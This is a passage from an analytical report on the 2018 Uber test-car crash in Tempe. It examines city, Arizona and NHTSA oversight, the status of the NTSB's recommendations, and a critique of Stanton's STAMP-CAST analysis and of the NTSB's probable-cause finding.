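ATG decided how to run its tests, but it ran them on public roads. The city of Tempe designed the street where Herzberg died, the state of Arizona decided who could test cars there, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in Washington set standards for the cars. An investigator asks what each of these controllers could do to keep test cars away from people, and what information it had to act on.

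### The median and the signs

The median next to the crash site is about 71 feet wide, and in March 2018 an X-shaped strip of decorative red brick ran across it. The NTSB found that the brick looked like a pathway. The city did not want anyone to cross there and had put up four signs, each with a no-crossing symbol and a plaque directing pedestrians to use the crosswalk. Two stood on the median's eastern edge, about 30 feet north and 130 feet south of the point of impact.

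Those two signs faced the northbound road. After the crash, the city added a second sign to each post so people could also read them from the median. Before that, it seems, a person starting from the median, as Herzberg did, would have seen only the backs of the nearest signs, and the bricks underfoot would have made walking there look normal.

The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north, at Curry Road, about 70 seconds away at Herzberg's estimated walking pace. The next one to the south was 2,700 feet away. No established walkway connected the bricks to the Curry Road crosswalk, and this stretch of the avenue had no sidewalks. NTSB investigators could not find out how Herzberg reached the median, so nobody knows whether the bricks influenced her route.

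The lighting probably mattered less. Six street lamps stood within about 600 feet of the site, and five were working when police arrived. The broken one was 158 feet further north, beyond the point of impact, and the two nearest lamps were on the side the car approached from. Investigators concluded that the lamps lit Herzberg's path well enough for the operator to see her.

The city had little feedback to suggest a problem. Its ten-year crash history included no pedestrian deaths or injuries, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a true rate of three injuries a decade would still produce a decade without any about 5 percent of the time. A count of people crossing would have shown much sooner whether pedestrians were obeying the signs. The city counted people along the avenue in June 2018, at the NTSB's request, and recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 bicyclists in 24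 hours, though a nearby musical event had probably raised the numbers, perhaps considerably.

The city also replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. The rocks are a stronger control than a sign because they deter people who ignore signs, but they protect only one spot on the test route. The NTSB made no recommendation to the city.

### Herzberg's crossing

Arizona law requires a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles, and it requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road. The NTSB found that Herzberg had not yielded as required and that drug use had possibly impaired her perception and judgement.

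The pedestrian's blood contained 2.126 micrograms of methamphetamine per millilitre, a level that the NTSB says strongly indicates impairment and chronic misuse. In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, put it at about ten times a therapeutic dose. The tests found no alcohol, and the only marijuana product in her blood was inactive. She was also hard to see from the side because she wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car, and its small headlight pointed across the road.

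She could have seen the car's headlights from 350 feet away. Investigators could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake for her. That last assumption would not have been absurd. By the earlier estimate of her pace, she would have cleared the car's path if it had arrived just over a second later. A driver who saw her from 350 feet could have delayed the car that much by braking at about 0.13 g, roughly a seventh of the car's maximum braking.

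Landsberg noted that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in darkness and over 70 percent between intersections, and that about 40 percent of the pedestrians killed are under the influence of alcohol. He cited these figures to argue, fairly, that pedestrians share responsibility for their own safety. A company testing cars at night could also have predicted such a crossing from them.

### What Arizona asked before testing

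Governor Doug Ducey welcomed Uber's test cars to Arizona at the end of 2016. Uber had moved them from California because of a regulatory dispute, according to KJZZ's *What Does Arizona Need To Do To Be Ready For Autonomous Cars?* (2017). California had adopted rules for testing automated vehicles in 2014 and, unlike Arizona, required companies to obtain a permit.

Arizona's policy rested on an executive order Ducey signed in August 2015. Its only condition specific to automated driving was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, should direct the car's movement if necessary. The U.S. Department of Energy's policy summary, *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, adds that this person needed a driving licence and the company's authorisation. State agencies had to support testing. A Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee was to advise the Arizona Department of Transportation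 (ADOT) and help the technology advance, two goals that can conflict.

The order did not direct ADOT to require applications. Kevin Biesty, ADOT's deputy director for policy, described the result to the *Arizona Republic*: "you just need to be a registered, insured vehicle just like anybody else" (quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Arizona Issues New Rules On Testing Self-Driving Cars*).

Ducey signed a new order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required a company that wanted to test cars with nobody inside to give ADOT a written statement acknowledging, among other things, that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, and that it could bring itself to a safe state if the driving system failed. ADOT had no procedure for checking these statements. A company testing with a person in the car only had to obey the existing laws. ATG always had an operator in the car, so it submitted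 nothing under either order.

It is easy to see why the state drew the line there, because an empty car seems more dangerous than an occupied one. But the distinction works only if the person in the car is supervising it. In STAMP's terms, Arizona's process model equated an occupied driver's seat with a working controller, and the state had arranged no feedback that could correct it. It did not ask ATG for any of these facts:

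- how many people sat in each car, and whether that number had changed
- how often supervisors watched the recordings of operators, and how many operators they had caught using phones
- which of the car's factory-fitted safety systems were off during tests, and what the ADS did in an emergency
- how often operators had to take over

ATG knew most of this already and could have collected the rest.

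### Power without feedback

Arizona had the power to stop the tests, and used it eight days after the crash, when the governor told ADOT to suspend ATG's permission to test in the state. But the state had no way of knowing that it should act sooner.

A regulator without information about the companies it oversees cannot tell a careful test programme from a careless one, so it has to treat them alike. It can allow every company to test, ban them all, or wait for a loss obvious enough to be noticed without a reporting system. Arizona allowed every company to test and then waited for such a loss. Deaths are a particularly poor signal to wait for, because they are so rare that even a very dangerous fleet can seem safe for a long time.

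The constraint Arizona was best placed to enforce was that no test car may drive itself on a public road without a working controller. To enforce it, the state had to keep receiving evidence about the controllers.

### Would a review have caught the problem?

California, by comparison, requires a company testing with an operator in the car to train its operators, test first under controlled conditions, and have the operator either driving or actively monitoring the car. The company may not charge passengers a fare, and it must report crashes and, once a year, how often the automated system disengaged. Officials at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles review each application and can ask for more before they approve it. By January 2019 they had approved 62 permits of this type.

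California therefore received information that Arizona did not, but its process might not have prevented the crash. ATG's operator training and closed-course work could have met California's conditions, and the NTSB lists San Francisco among the five places where ATG tested, which implies that California had approved ATG. The NTSB also cites criticism by Koopman and Osyk, who study the safety of automated vehicles, that a developer can improve its annual disengagement figures by making the system slower to disengage, even if this is more dangerous.

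ATG brought its cars to Arizona around the end of 2016 and cut its crews from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. If Arizona had reviewed an application when the cars arrived, it would presumably have approved two-person crews. The state would have learned that ATG had later removed this safeguard only if it required companies to report changes or reviewed them regularly. Good written procedures would not have been enough either. ATG had a sound written rule against phones, so a useful reviewer would have asked for records showing how ATG enforced it.

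The NTSB made two recommendations to Arizona. It asked the state to require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators (H-19-49), and to have a group of experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit (H-19-50). An expert who read such a plan might well have asked what would happen if a lone operator looked away while the ADS was withholding braking. But neither recommendation explicitly requires the state to keep checking after granting a permit.

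### Voluntary reports to Washington

NHTSA regulates vehicles, and the states regulate drivers. An automated test car does not fit this division because software drives it while a person supervises. Sumwalt told the Senate that it may not be immediately clear who controls such a car, and that without suitable policies from NHTSA and the states, the public is exposed to potentially unsafe testing.

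ATG's Volvo met every federal standard that applied to it, even after ATG added its sensors and computers. NHTSA did not require cars to have collision warning or automatic emergency braking, so ATG and Volvo broke no federal standard when they arranged for City Safety to switch off.

NHTSA had only guidance for automated driving itself. In September 2016, the agency proposed that developers send it a safety self-assessment, and raised the possibility of making this compulsory later. The September 2017 version of the guidance, which was current at the time of the crash, listed 12 subjects for these reports, including object detection and data recording. Sending one was voluntary, and NHTSA did not approve or reject those it received. Companies were only "encouraged to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor operators' attention.

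By November 2019, 16 companies had submitted a report, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. ATG submitted one in November 2018, almost eight months after the crash. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, many of the reports contain little meaningful safety or technical information.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to make the reports compulsory (H-19-47) and to evaluate them continually, including by checking whether companies adequately monitor their operators (H-19-48). NHTSA (2020) replied that it knew of no consensus among developers about how to evaluate such information for safety. It considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest route to transparency and safety, and did not think compulsory reports appropriate "at this time". It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement.

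This argument is stronger against H-19-48 than against H-19-47. An agency that does not yet know how to grade reports can still collect them, and comparing reports from every developer is one way to learn. Some questions also do not need an agreed measure. The NTSB accepts that nobody has a standard test of how well an ADS perceives the road, but an official can ask without one whether anyone watches the operators, or whether the car's own emergency braking is on.

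### The case against early rules

The case for restraint in regulation starts from the number of people who die in ordinary cars. ADOT, explaining why it embraced the technology, wrote that automated vehicles could "virtually eliminate" the crashes that killed 891 people in Arizona in 2015. Sumwalt, who favoured stricter oversight, also saw enormous potential in them and told the Senate that 36,560 people had died on American roads in 2018. If automation eventually prevented only a tenth of those deaths, a seemingly cautious rule that delayed it by a month would lead to about 300 more deaths, which might never be traced back to the rule.

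Regulators who set a standard before they understand the technology may write the wrong measure into law, and California's disengagement counts are a plausible example. Rules can also drive companies away. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market advocacy group, says companies in California have waited over two years between proposing to deploy automated vehicles and putting them on the road. It credits Arizona's lighter approach with making the state a national leader.

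These objections apply more to some rules than to others. The Goldwater Institute's figure concerns deployment, meaning service to the public. ATG was testing with an operator, and California had issued dozens of permits for that kind of testing. The NTSB's request to Arizona was for a plan covering crashes and inattentive operators, not for a performance standard for software. Researchers had studied operator inattention in other industries for decades.

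Pennsylvania's experience suggests that such a review need not drive developers out. The state's transport department published testing guidance in July 2018, strongly influenced by the Tempe crash. For tests above 25 mph, the department asks for either a second person in the front or extra training for a lone operator. Applying for a permit is voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied by November 2019. Officials asked each company for more documents or explanations, then gave it a permit. The department told the NTSB that companies value the permit as a stamp of approval.

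Weak oversight can cause delays too. ATG stopped all testing on public roads for nine months after the crash, far longer than it would have needed to write a risk plan. The best level of regulation is still unsettled, and the NTSB concedes that no comprehensive study has measured whether state rules make testing safer. But regulators have to weigh the burden of a review against the harm from the crashes it might prevent, including setbacks to the technology.

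### Where the recommendations stand in 2026

The NTSB sent out its recommendations on 11 December 2019 and asked for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2019). NHTSA replied in time and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable, but the NTSB has not done so. The table combines the closing date from *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* with the statuses from the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, as updated on 21 April 2026.

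| Number | Addressed to | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require safety self-assessments from companies that test | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the reports continually | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a risk plan | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting permits | Open, awaiting response |
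| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to do both of the things asked of Arizona | Closed 15 December 2020 |

AAMVA represents the state officials who run vehicle licensing. The current edition of its advice to them, *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems*, has sections on applications and permits for testing, but states don't have to follow it.

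At the federal level, the NTSB's April 2026 summary still lists no risk-management requirements for testing automated vehicles on public roads, and the self-assessments remain voluntary and unevaluated. A 2021 order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA. This gives the agency a source of feedback it lacked in 2018, but only after a crash has happened.

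Arizona now has a statute in place of the governor's orders. The legislature passed it in 2021, writing much of the March 2018 order into law, according to ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company may still run an automated car on public roads if a licensed driver able to take over is present. Only driverless cars need a written statement and a plan for dealing with the police.

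Companies that test with an operator now submit ADOT's form *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITH Driver*, affirming that their cars comply with the law and that only trained, authorised people will operate or monitor them. Tesla submitted its self-certification on 19 September 2025 and was approved that month, according to ABC15's *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona* (2025). The form is an improvement because ADOT can use it to learn who is testing. But companies don't have to affirm that they have a plan for crash risk or inattentive operators, and ATG could probably have signed the form in good faith on the day of the crash.

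ADOT has limited power to request more information. Under Justia's *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025), it may do so once it has evidence that an automated vehicle is probably not in safe mechanical condition and is likely to endanger people. The state therefore needs some of the feedback before it can request the rest. The condition would also be hard to apply to the Tempe crash, because the car was mechanically sound. It is unclear whether "mechanical condition" covers software, and even less clear whether it covers an operator's attention. A bill introduced in 2026, Arizona Senate's *autonomous vehicles; safety; data* (2026), proposed amending both this section and the one on who may operate an automated car.

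## The published STAMP-CAST analysis, checked against the final evidence

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) applied STAMP and CAST to the Tempe crash eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. Stanton wrote it for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research organisation that was running a government-funded trial to find out whether Britain should investigate road crashes as it already investigates air, rail and marine accidents.

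Stanton wanted to choose a method for that work. The report applies eight accident analysis methods to the same crash and recommends one of them, AcciMap. The STAMP-CAST part is a diagram and about 300 words of explanation. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, *Safety Science*, 2019), an article with the same title as the report, repeats this part almost word for word in its supplementary material.

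Stanton took the facts from news stories and the NTSB's four-page *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*. Stanton warned that details might change during the investigation, but thought this unlikely to affect the comparison of methods. That is probably right, since all eight analyses used the same facts. Changes in the details matter more to anyone who reads the analysis to learn why the crash happened.

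### Fourteen flaws on seven levels

Stanton sorts control flaws into three classes, based on Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*:

- Inadequate enforcement of constraints. Nobody identified a hazard, for example, or the controller's rules do not keep the process within safe limits.
- Inadequate execution of a control action. A controller gives a command, but a communication flaw, a faulty actuator or a delay stops it from taking effect.
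- Inadequate or missing feedback. The designers provided none, or it arrives late, or a sensor gives wrong information.

The diagram has seven levels and fourteen labelled flaws, which the table groups by level.

| Level | Flaws that Stanton identifies |
|---|---|
| International: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and Volvo | No standards for vehicle automation; Volvo allowed Uber to disable City Safety |
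| Federal and state government | No regulations for testing automated vehicles; no risk assessment for the tests |
| Agencies, industry associations and the local council | No standards from SAE, the automotive engineers' society, for testing automation on the road; a paved median that looked like a crossing |
| Uber | Training and procedures that did not guard against phone use; the unrecognised hazard of disabling City Safety |
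| Police and Uber's supervisors | Police did not detect and arrest Herzberg while she was under the influence of drugs |
| Operator and vehicle automation | The operator did not brake; City Safety was disabled; nothing warned the operator of the pedestrian |
| Operating environment | Herzberg did not obey the crossing sign; the ADS at first misclassified her |

Some of the analysis has held up well. Stanton included Volvo, which had enabled ATG to switch off City Safety, and the city of Tempe, whose decorative bricks looked like a path. The NTSB lists neither among its contributing factors. An analyst who must consider every controller is more likely to notice those that an official finding leaves out.

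The same habit also produces weak entries, such as the one for the police. NTSB investigators could not find out what Herzberg did in the hours and days before the crash, so there is no evidence that an officer had a chance to stop her. Stanton puts Uber's supervisors on the same level but lists no flaw for them. This is the diagram's most important gap above the level of the car, because the final record shows that supervisors rarely watched the recordings of operators.

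The entry on SAE needs a correction. In March 2015, three years before the crash, an SAE committee published guidelines for testing prototype automated vehicles on public roads. According to the NTSB, the guidelines set no performance criteria or test procedures, so Stanton was right that no standard existed in the strict sense. But they covered operator training and oversight and the choice of test routes, so Stanton is wrong to say elsewhere in the RAC Foundation report that Uber had no technical guidance on testing regimes. An investigator who knew about the guidelines would ask whether ATG had used them and, if not, why.

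Stanton's account also overlooks which way the signs faced. It describes Herzberg as failing to obey a small, unlit sign and classes this as an ineffective control action. But the two signs nearest to her faced the road, as the preliminary report had already mentioned, so from the median she would have seen only their backs. In Stanton's classification, the flaw fits better under inadequate execution, because the city's instruction probably never reached her. A larger or brighter sign facing the same way would have made no difference. Stanton's proposal to fence off such medians would have worked regardless of the signs.

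Stanton also places Volvo oddly in the diagram, beside ISO and above the federal government, which Volvo does not control. Volvo's important relationship in this crash was with ATG, because City Safety and the ADS used the same brakes. Stanton acknowledges that STAMP assumes a hierarchy and that real relationships do not always form one. Here the hierarchy obscured the conflict between the two braking systems, which was one of the companies' actual reasons for turning City Safety off.

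### What the final record changed

The STAMP-CAST text is so short that some of its factual assumptions appear only in other parts of Stanton's report. The table compares the main assumptions with the NTSB's final findings.

| Question | Stanton's account | Final record | Origin of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what order did the ADS classify Herzberg? | Unknown object, car, bicycle | Vehicle, other, vehicle, several switches between vehicle and other, bicycle, other, bicycle | The preliminary report |
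| Did it ever identify her as a pedestrian? | Yes, at the third attempt | Never | Stanton's reading; the third class in the preliminary report is "bicycle" |
| Why was City Safety off? | To avoid an erratic ride caused by false detections | Possible radar interference, and no priority between conflicting braking commands | Stanton's reading; the preliminary report gives no reason |
| Did anything trigger its braking? | Yes, but it could not respond | No; it was inactive, and the ADS withheld its own braking | Stanton's reading |
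| Was the street lit? | No | Yes; five of six nearby lamps were working | Stanton's reading; the preliminary report mentions roadway lighting |
| How long were the operator's eyes off the road? | 6 minutes 47 seconds, over 25 percent of the time | 34 percent of 31.5 minutes in motion | A police figure for a shorter period |

The last row is hardly an error, because the two investigations covered different parts of the trip and reached similar results. Tempe police counted 204 looks down over 11.8 miles, totaling 6 minutes 47 seconds, or about 31 percent of the 22 minutes they examined.

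The mistake about lighting is harder to excuse, because the NTSB stated plainly in its preliminary report that lighting was present. It also noted that the lamps did not directly illuminate the section where Herzberg crossed, which may explain the mistake. The error matters because it makes the crash look partly unavoidable. Stanton recommended better street lighting, although the NTSB found the existing lamps sufficient.

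The confusion over braking weakens the analysis most. Like many journalists, Stanton mistook Uber's reason for restricting the ADS's own emergency braking for its reason for switching off Volvo's City Safety. As a result, Stanton's account treats City Safety as the only automatic braking that was missing. The diagram omits ATG's decision to restrict the ADS, although the preliminary report describes that decision in two sentences.

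That omission affects Stanton's recommendation to leave a car's built-in safety systems intact. The recommendation is sensible as a general rule, but ATG and Volvo would first have had to resolve the two technical conflicts between their systems. Even with City Safety on, the ADS would have delayed any braking decision by one second.

Stanton's phrase "early misclassification" also makes it sound as if the ADS eventually recognised Herzberg. The preliminary report mentioned "varying expectations of future travel path", from which a careful reader could have inferred that predicting her movement was a separate problem. Nobody relying on public sources in early 2019 could have known that the ADS discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

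### Control or feedback?

Stanton concludes that there were failures at all levels, "to do mainly with control rather than feedback". This is correct by a count of the labels, since twelve of the fourteen concern control. Stanton labels the paved median "not provided through system design", which belongs to the feedback class, although a misleading path is not an obvious case of missing feedback. The lack of a warning to the operator, which Stanton labels a communications failure, could come under either execution or feedback.

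The final report confirms that the ADS gave no alert when it began to suppress braking. It also reveals at least three feedback gaps that are missing from the diagram:

- ATG's supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings of operators.
- Arizona had no application process through which it could learn how ATG ran its tests.
- NHTSA did not require companies to send safety self-assessments and did not evaluate those it received.

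If these were added to Stanton's fourteen flaws, control flaws would still outnumber feedback flaws by twelve to five. But the count proves little, because many of the flaws involve both. A testing permit is a control action because the state can refuse it, and the application is feedback because the state learns from it what the company plans to do. Stanton recorded Arizona's lack of rules as missing control, but it would be equally correct to record it as missing feedback.

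Stanton blames phone use on poor training and procedures, which are failures of control. The final record shows that ATG had banned phone use and reviewed the ban with operators during their training, but did not regularly check whether they obeyed it. On this point, the new evidence places the main flaw in feedback rather than control, which changes the remedy. More training would have strengthened a control that already existed, while regularly reviewing the recordings would have shown supervisors that it was not working.

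Other failures remain failures of control on any reading. ATG put only one operator in the car, suppressed the ADS's braking and switched off City Safety without an adequate replacement. Stanton was therefore right about the extent of the control failures but wrong to contrast them with feedback, because missing feedback helps explain why the people in charge did not correct them.

Stanton's conclusion was partly due to the evidence available. The preliminary report mentions a camera facing the operator but not whether anyone watched its recordings, and the NTSB published its findings about the supervisors only in November 2019. But other gaps were already visible. News stories had reported that Arizona did not require special permits, and NHTSA's voluntary guidance had been public since 2017.

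Stanton's view of the method may have contributed too. The report describes STAMP-CAST as "more suited to technical and control failures" than to environmental or complex human and organisational factors. This limitation is strange for a model whose basic unit is a loop of control and feedback. An analyst who expects the method to reveal mostly control failures may look less hard for missing feedback.

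### Labels without reasons

The central question in CAST is why each controller's actions made sense at the time. Stanton's general description of the method allows for this by including the context of decisions, a category for flaws in mental models, and a second stage in which the analyst examines key people in more detail. The Tempe analysis has no entry for anyone's mental model and no second stage. It records that the operator did not brake, but not what she believed about the car or why looking away seemed safe.

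Herzberg is the only person whose reasons the STAMP-CAST text discusses. Stanton suggests that she ignored the sign because the paved walkway lay on her preferred route, the night was dark and the sign was small. The route is uncertain. Stanton describes her as heading directly for a homeless shelter, but the NTSB could not even establish how she had reached the median.

Stanton does suggest reasons for the operator's alleged viewing in a fault tree, a separate analysis in the same report: eight-hour shifts, repetitive work, being alone in the car and complacency about the automation. An investigator using CAST is supposed to examine these circumstances, and including them would have made the STAMP-CAST analysis much better.

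Stanton's analysis also identifies neither a hazard, in the method's sense of a dangerous state of the whole system, nor a safety constraint that would prevent one. It uses the word "hazard" for items such as time lags and communication flaws. Without a safety constraint, a reader cannot judge whether the lack of an international standard mattered as much as the lack of a warning to the operator, and the diagram presents both simply as flaws.

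A CAST analysis also covers changes over time. Stanton and colleagues recommend two testers in each vehicle, but their diagram does not label the operator as working alone or show that ATG had previously used two people. The method allows such changes to be included. As they point out, some users of STAMP-CAST trace a system's movement from safe to unsafe by adding causal loop diagrams, which show how influences reinforce or counteract one another.

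The analysis completes the second step of CAST and begins the third, producing a control structure with flaws marked on it. It illustrates which levels of a system the method can represent, and in 2019 it was useful to see Volvo, the city and the regulators alongside the operator. However, it does not explain the decisions that put the car on the road in that condition.

### Other analyses using STAMP

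No other CAST analysis of the Tempe crash was found. Others may exist, since a student thesis, a talk at one of MIT's STAMP workshops or a paper in another language would be easy to miss.

The closest related work is *STPA*, a conference abstract from MIT that applies the STPA method to a real self-driving project. It covers path planning, perception, safety driver training and programme management, all of which were also at issue in Tempe. But the abstract does not identify the project or mention the crash, and STPA is used to anticipate possible losses rather than to explain past ones.

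The only known CAST analysis of the crash is therefore a short one that exists in two nearly identical versions. Nobody appears to have published a CAST analysis based on the NTSB's final report or the detailed factual reports in its docket.

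## How the NTSB's findings compare with a system-theoretic account

NTSB investigators did not use STAMP, but most of their findings fit into a control structure with little change. The two accounts differ mainly over the NTSB's statement of probable cause, because it puts the operator ahead of everyone else.

### What the law requires

The U.S. Code requires the NTSB to establish the "facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of each accident it investigates, as did the version in force at the time of the crash (*General authority*, 2017). Other federal agencies may take part in the investigation but not in the decision about probable cause.

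The NTSB's rules of procedure, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), allow it to determine "one or more probable causes". Neither the statute's section on investigations nor the matching rule defines "probable cause" or mentions contributing factors, so the agency has considerable freedom to word and order its conclusions.

For Tempe, the NTSB chose a single probable cause. This was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the ADS, "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed three contributing factors at ATG, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture:

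- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"

The last two factors the NTSB lists are "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk" and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

### Nineteen findings and one probable cause

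The NTSB's 19 numbered findings are distributed quite differently across the levels of the control structure, as the table shows. The sorting is an inference, and a few findings could fit more than one level.

| Level | Findings | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS and City Safety, as ATG set them up | 4 to 8 | 5 |
| The operator | 9 and 10 | 2 |
| ATG's management of operators and of safety | 11 to 16 | 6 |
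| State and federal oversight | 17 to 19 | 3 |
| The pedestrian | 3 | 1 |
| Factors ruled out, and the emergency response | 1 and 2 | 2 |

Eleven findings therefore concern ATG. Seven of them are criticisms of its conduct before the crash, compared with two findings about the operator. In findings 8, 14 and 16, the NTSB credits the company with improvements after the crash, and finding 6 is a general statement that the danger of a developmental system depends on the safeguards around it. In one of the two findings about the operator, the NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

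The verbs in the NTSB's findings are more informative than the number of findings, because an investigator can split one fault into three findings or merge three into one. The NTSB finds that the operator's distraction "led to" her failure to detect Herzberg in time, and that ATG's safety culture and its neglect of complacency contributed to the crash or its circumstances. It is more cautious about ATG's braking rule, the deactivation of City Safety and the removal of the second operator, saying only that these increased the risks of testing or removed protection against them.

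In finding 18, the NTSB criticises Arizona for having no safety-focused approval process, but it links this to the crash only in its list of contributing factors, not in any of its findings. The link is uncertain, because ATG could probably have satisfied a reviewer in 2016 and then removed the second operator a year later.

No finding concerns Volvo or the city of Tempe.

### Layers and controls

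The NTSB bases much of its analysis on layers of "safety redundancy", meaning safeguards that can each prevent a crash if another fails. City Safety was one layer and the second operator was another. A STAMP analyst would list the same safeguards but call them controls. Both accounts also begin with a mechanically sound car, extend up to the federal government, and treat ATG's failure to check on its operators as a serious fault.

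The safeguards in Tempe depended on one another, although the word "layer" suggests that each works independently. ATG's engineers had designed the ADS to wait for an operator to intervene, but nobody was supervising the operator. The NTSB partly recognises this dependence. It notes that the effect of removing one layer depends on what the others can do, and it considers the change to a single operator more significant because the car's automatic safeguards were limited. However, it doesn't establish whether anyone at ATG considered these decisions together.

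Unlike CAST, the NTSB also ranks the causes, but it gives no criterion for the ranking. One possible criterion, whether the crash would have happened without a given factor, does not single out the operator. By the NTSB's own evidence, an attentive operator, City Safety, ATG's revised software or a more cautious pedestrian might each have prevented the crash.

CAST does not rank causes, which is also a drawback, because a company with limited time needs to know what to fix first and a diagram in which every flaw looks equally important is little help. But a ranking of causes does not necessarily show what to fix first either, since ATG could easily have responded to one by replacing the operator and leaving every other flaw in place.

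### Where the explanation stops

The NTSB gives a short technical or operational reason for each of ATG's main decisions. A CAST analyst would also ask who approved each decision, what those people believed about the operators' attention, and what they knew about the other decisions. The NTSB instead turns to ATG's safety culture. Its general description may be correct, but it doesn't show how a particular engineer or manager came to think the arrangement was safe enough.

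The NTSB says even less about Volvo's role. Volvo was a party to the investigation and so supplied technical help, but the NTSB does not assess its part in the decision to switch off City Safety.

The NTSB also did not examine ATG's choice of test vehicle. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that ATG should have tested its software on a smaller car, because SUVs are more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit. The studies Green cites found that this risk was 50 to 340 percent higher for SUVs and similar vehicles, after adjusting for speed. Green concedes that Herzberg might have died anyway. Still, the choice of vehicle belongs in a systems account because it affects how much harm a crash does when every other control has failed.

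### What investigators have and a method does not

These omissions are not due to a lack of legal power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, NTSB investigators can:

- enter property, take possession of wreckage and copy records
- question anyone with relevant knowledge
- issue subpoenas for testimony and evidence, including personal electronic devices
- decide when and how anyone tests the evidence

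A company that is a party to an NTSB investigation and reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give investigators the results. ATG was a party, which may help explain why the NTSB could describe the company's internal and external reviews in such detail.

CAST relies on evidence gathered by other means. Stanton's analysis contained factual errors about the lighting and City Safety that no framework could have corrected. NTSB investigators settled both points by visiting the site at night and questioning the companies. The two approaches would work best together, with investigators using CAST while they can still ask witnesses the questions it leaves open.

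The party system also gave the organisations more opportunity than the operator to explain their side, a bias that matters for a CAST analysis. Only organisations and people who can provide qualified technical staff may become parties. ATG, Volvo and the Arizona Department of Transportation qualified, while the operator was a witness. A witness may bring one representative to an interview, who is not allowed to add to the testimony. There is no sign that the bias softened the NTSB's view of ATG, but it may have made the company's technical reasons easier to record than the operator's beliefs about the car.

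### The case against naming the operator

Green agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis and calls its conclusion astonishing. The argument has four steps:

1. People cannot stay alert for long while passively watching a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB accepts this.
2. ATG gave the operator exactly that task, then removed her colleague and took no effective countermeasures.
3. Her inattention was therefore a predictable result of the way ATG had designed the job.
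4. The cause lies with those who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the death. ATG had months, and the operator had seconds.

Green suspects that the NTSB was following an old transport safety convention, which Green traces to the aviation safety official Jerome Lederer. Under this convention, the probable cause is the event closest to the accident, and the contributing factors are more remote. If so, the NTSB applied it inconsistently. Herzberg walked into the car's path during the same few seconds in which the ADS withheld braking, yet the statement lists her crossing only as a contributing factor and omits the ADS's failure.

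Green also offers psychological explanations. People tend to see the nearest event as the cause, explain conduct by character rather than circumstances, and judge a decision by its outcome. The video of the operator looking down may have made her guilt seem obvious, because it showed a few seconds of her conduct and none of ATG's. Green admits not knowing whether the video influenced the NTSB. The same caution applies to the other biases, since an investigator could reach the same conclusion without them.

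Green also cites a 2009 review by Holden in which the NTSB had named a human cause in 26 of 27 accidents. This alone does not prove bias, because people help operate nearly all transport. A 1978 mid-air collision over San Diego is more telling. The NTSB first named the pilots' behaviour as the probable cause, but ten years later issued a new report that placed the fault in the air traffic control system. The agency can therefore name a system as the probable cause when it chooses to.

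The third step of Green's argument is strong, but the fourth does not necessarily follow from it, because a predictable lapse can still be partly a choice. The evidence also does not support Green's conclusion that the operator's looking away had no effect on the outcome, since the braking estimates suggest that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. If Green were right, part of the case against ATG would also fail, because it would have made no difference if supervisors had watched the recordings and corrected where operators looked.

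Green is also inconsistent about Herzberg. Green objects to saying that the operator could have acted differently, because this ignores her circumstances, but calls Herzberg's crossing a major cause on the grounds that she could have looked and waited. A systems account would explain both women's actions in terms of what each could see and expect.

### How far the replies succeed

The NTSB expressly does not aim to assign fault or blame, but someone who reads only its causal statement could easily conclude that the operator was mainly to blame. The statement uses the word "failure", which is evaluative because a person can fail only at something she was supposed to do.

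The NTSB expects software under development to make errors, so a test programme needs other safeguards to catch them. For this reason, the NTSB left the ADS out of the probable cause. On this view, everyone should have anticipated this kind of ADS failure, and the unexpected event was that the person assigned to catch it was not watching.

But the NTSB makes a similar point about people, describing humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. If a predictable software failure is a background condition rather than the main cause, so is a predictable failure of attention, and the main cause becomes ATG's lack of a safeguard against both happening at once. The best objection is that the operator, unlike the software, made a deliberate choice. That objection is much stronger if she was watching television than if she was reading work messages.

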